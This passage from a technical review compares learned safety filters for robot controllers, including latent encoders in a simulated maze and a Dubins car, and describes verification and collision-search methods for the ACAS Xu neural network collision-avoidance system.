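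Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, address this last problem with a method that adapts while the robot runs. Their filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. They call the guarantee soft because it limits the long-run average error, not the chance of error at any particular step.

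### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used both methods to compare three encoders in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball to a goal through a U-shaped corridor with a block at a random position. The encoders received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes. If the filter rejected an action, the ball braked instead.

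The encoders differed in how they used the safety labels:

- The planner latent came from a world model trained without safety labels. The filter's classifier learned from the labels afterwards.
- The jointly trained latent came from the same kind of world model, with an added training loss for predicting the labels.
- The safety latent came from a separate encoder trained only on safety information. The filter used this encoder, while the planner kept its own.

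The separate encoder follows earlier work, including *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether safety filters can be built on existing vision networks.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested directly whether each latent contained the block's position by creating 600 scene pairs. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter separated a pair if it rejected the action in the hazardous scene and accepted it in the safe one.

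The table gives the results with the limit on accepted hazards set at 2%.

| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |

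The filter on the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the other two while missing a similar share of hazards. Results from the scene pairs suggest that this is because moving the block changed the safety latent far more than the other latents. The distance between the two scenes of a pair was 88% of the typical distance between different pairs in the safety latent, 1% in the jointly trained latent and about 0.001% in the planner latent. The filter on the planner latent treated the two actions in every pair alike, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in the other 116.

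Calibration did not reveal this weakness. The filter on the planner latent stayed within the overall limit, although it accepted more than one in seven of the hazards caused by the block. A designer who knows which objects matter can calculate a separate miss rate for each. Scene pairs need a simulator that can move one object without changing anything else, and they test only for objects the designer has thought of.

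### More goals, but also more wall contacts

In the next test, the planner ran with each filter in the same 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. The table's first two columns are percentages of those 109, and the last two are percentages of all 150. "Stopped" means the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. The full-state filter received the ball's and block's positions directly from the simulator.

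| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Not applicable | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the filter on the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer contacts. But it hit a wall in 6% of episodes, more often than with any other filter. This may be partly because the filters on the other two latents stopped the ball so often that it had fewer chances to hit anything. The full-state filter stopped the ball as rarely as the safety-latent filter and had half as many wall contacts, though the difference is only four or five episodes.

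The filter on the safety latent also used a different classifier in this test, trained together with its encoder. That classifier refused 19.4% of safe actions in the logged data, while the classifier in the earlier comparison refused 16.1%. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover any of these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner's actions weren't random.

### What the overlap can and can't predict

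Dividing the latents more finely reduced the overlap for all three encoders:

| Latent clusters | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| 200 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |

The safety latent had the lowest overlap every time, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of 100 clusters. The overlap was less informative about the other two latents. With 200 clusters, the jointly trained latent had a lower overlap than the planner latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

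An encoding with a high overlap can still contain useful information about safety. The 96,000 training transitions filled 900 cells (100 clusters times nine action bins), or about 107 per cell. About one transition in six was a hazard, so a cell was likely to be free of hazards only if the encoding separated hazards from safe transitions very well. A trained classifier can distinguish the two within a cell, which is why the filter on the planner latent refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%.

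Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from the encoding. Although the full state contained everything relevant, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received that state, more than with the safety latent. With only the ball's position and velocity, which omit the block, it refused 55.6%, far more than with the planner latent, which also barely encoded the block. As with added features, presenting the same information differently can make the boundary easier to learn.

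The experiment doesn't show that a separate encoder is always best. It covered one maze and one type of world model, and the encoders differed in more than their use of safety labels. The planner and jointly trained latents came from vision transformers and each contained 192 numbers. The safety latent came from a convolutional network and contained 20, including the ball's position and velocity. A smaller latent may produce cells that follow the safety boundary more closely, whatever labels the encoder learned from. The jointly trained model also used only one weight for its safety loss, and a higher weight might have made it keep information about the block.

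The safety latent's advantage was greatest under strict limits. With a limit of 0.2%, its filter rejected 28% of safe actions, compared with 67% for the planner latent and 64% for the jointly trained one. With a limit of 20%, all three rejected about 4%.

### Comparing a learned boundary with an exact one

Logged data show which actions succeeded under a particular backup policy, but a better policy might have recovered from some of the hazards that this one could not. For a small system, engineers can instead calculate the true recoverable set on a fine grid and compare the learned boundary with it.

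Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, did this with a simulated Dubins car, which can only steer. The car moved at a fixed speed of 1 m/s, could turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, and had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its state had only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

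One filter was trained on the true state and another on the latent of a world model that received camera images and the heading. Both learned the lowest future margin with the same method and settings. The table gives the percentage of all states in each category, using the grid solution as the reference.

| Filter's input | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
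| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Images and heading | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The filters had similar overall accuracy but made different errors. About 22% of states were unsafe. The filter that used the true state missed about 5% of these unsafe states, and the image-based filter missed 1.4%. The image-based filter had moved the boundary outwards, which made it more cautious.

The image-based safety policy was slightly worse at steering away from danger, avoiding the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the policy that used the true state. The exact controller could avoid the obstacle from all 250, so every failure was a mistake by the learned policy. The image-based filter made fewer dangerous classification errors but had the less reliable policy, which shows why a designer should test the policy as well as the boundary.

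An exact boundary can also show where missing training data causes errors. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained another world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, a pattern that a single accuracy figure would not have revealed.

The car was an easy test for the encoder because the obstacle never moved and the heading was a separate input. The car problem was also simple enough to solve on a grid. The simulated robot arm had to lift one block without knocking over its neighbours, which was too complex to solve that way. Adding a filter to the arm reduced its failure rate from 36% to 20% in 50 runs. Without an exact solution, it isn't clear how many of the remaining failures a perfect filter could have prevented.

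### Making every input checkable

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. It bases this decision on the distance, direction and relative heading of an approaching aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. An early version stored its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks.

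A network can behave unexpectedly between the table entries it learned from. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding each input to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network:

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

The controller rounds its inputs before passing them to the network, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and a computer can check them all. A network that covered one combination of previous advisory and time had 860,672 possible inputs. Jia and Rinard evaluated all of them in 0.9 seconds on their larger network. A conventional verifier, which analyzes the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check one rule on the same network.

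These checks cover individual decisions, such as whether the network selects a strong left turn when an intruder is close on a particular side. They don't establish that a series of such decisions will keep the aircraft apart.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended rounding to the whole sequence of decisions. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flew straight, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the sensors had no errors, and the aircraft using the system followed every advisory immediately. They counted a near mid-air collision when the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

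Their search starts with all possible collisions, divided into about 1.27 million groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. For each group, the algorithm works backwards:

1. It calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
2. It finds every rounded state that overlaps this set and runs the network on each.
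3. It keeps the parts of the set where the network would have given that advisory, and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until nothing is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If nothing is left for any group, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches the edge of the range, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision.

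The search keeps the exact set of possible positions and uses the rounded state only to determine the advisory, so it avoids the errors that accumulate in a shield computed on a grid.

### The unsafe cases

The search found collisions in the rounded system, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then reran the simulations from the same starting positions with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

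In one case, an intruder approached at about 1,100 feet per second. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. A longer range might have prevented this, just as a longer sensor range lets a braking robot travel faster. In another case, an intruder approached from behind, and the network turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path after it was already clear.

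A third case involved a discontinuous encoding, an angle that wraps around at 180 degrees. The aircraft was turning weakly left when the intruder passed directly behind it. The intruder's true direction changed by about 1.3 degrees in that second, but the input jumped from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, and the network switched to a strong right turn. Sixteen seconds later, the aircraft were 471 feet apart. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused this violation, but they didn't repeat the run with an encoding that has no jump.

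Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no aircraft that collided was itself flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

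The search could also prove safety under narrower conditions. It found no path to a collision when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the rounding was finer, a proof that took 32 minutes. The system was unsafe when the aircraft's own speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The networks also passed when both speeds were fixed at values around 200 feet per second, so a test at one pair of speeds could have given false confidence.

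### What rounding changes

A proof that the rounded system is safe doesn't apply to the original system, because the original network may give an advisory between grid points that the search never considered. The proof applies in flight only if the aircraft uses the same rounding. But a collision found in the rounded system can be replayed in the original to confirm that it fails too.

Rounding also changes the controller's behaviour, because the advisory can now change only at cell edges. Jia and Rinard argue that the loss of accuracy is acceptable for this system because using the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively in earlier simulations.

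Bak and Tran's proof has another gap, because it checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they get 2,400 feet closer in that time. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead analyses the network separately from the aircraft's motion. It aims to prove safety over unlimited time, and notes that approximation errors prevented earlier methods from covering the whole controllable region.

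Exhaustive checking can also correct a network's errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared networks with the original decision tables at every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever a network differed. For simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems, the networks matched the tables at 99.65% and 97.77% of grid points on average. With the stored corrections, the combined systems matched at every point. That agreement does not show that the tables prevent every collision. Between grid points, the original systems interpolated, while the corrected ones use the nearest point.

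The number of possible inputs limits where this method can be used. Each of the simplified horizontal networks had 53,792 grid points, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would require about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system. Checking every camera image is impossible, because there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images even at 64 × 64 pixels in black and white. A designer could round a learned latent and check the controller on every resulting cell, but this wouldn't show whether the encoder puts images of dangerous situations in the right cells.
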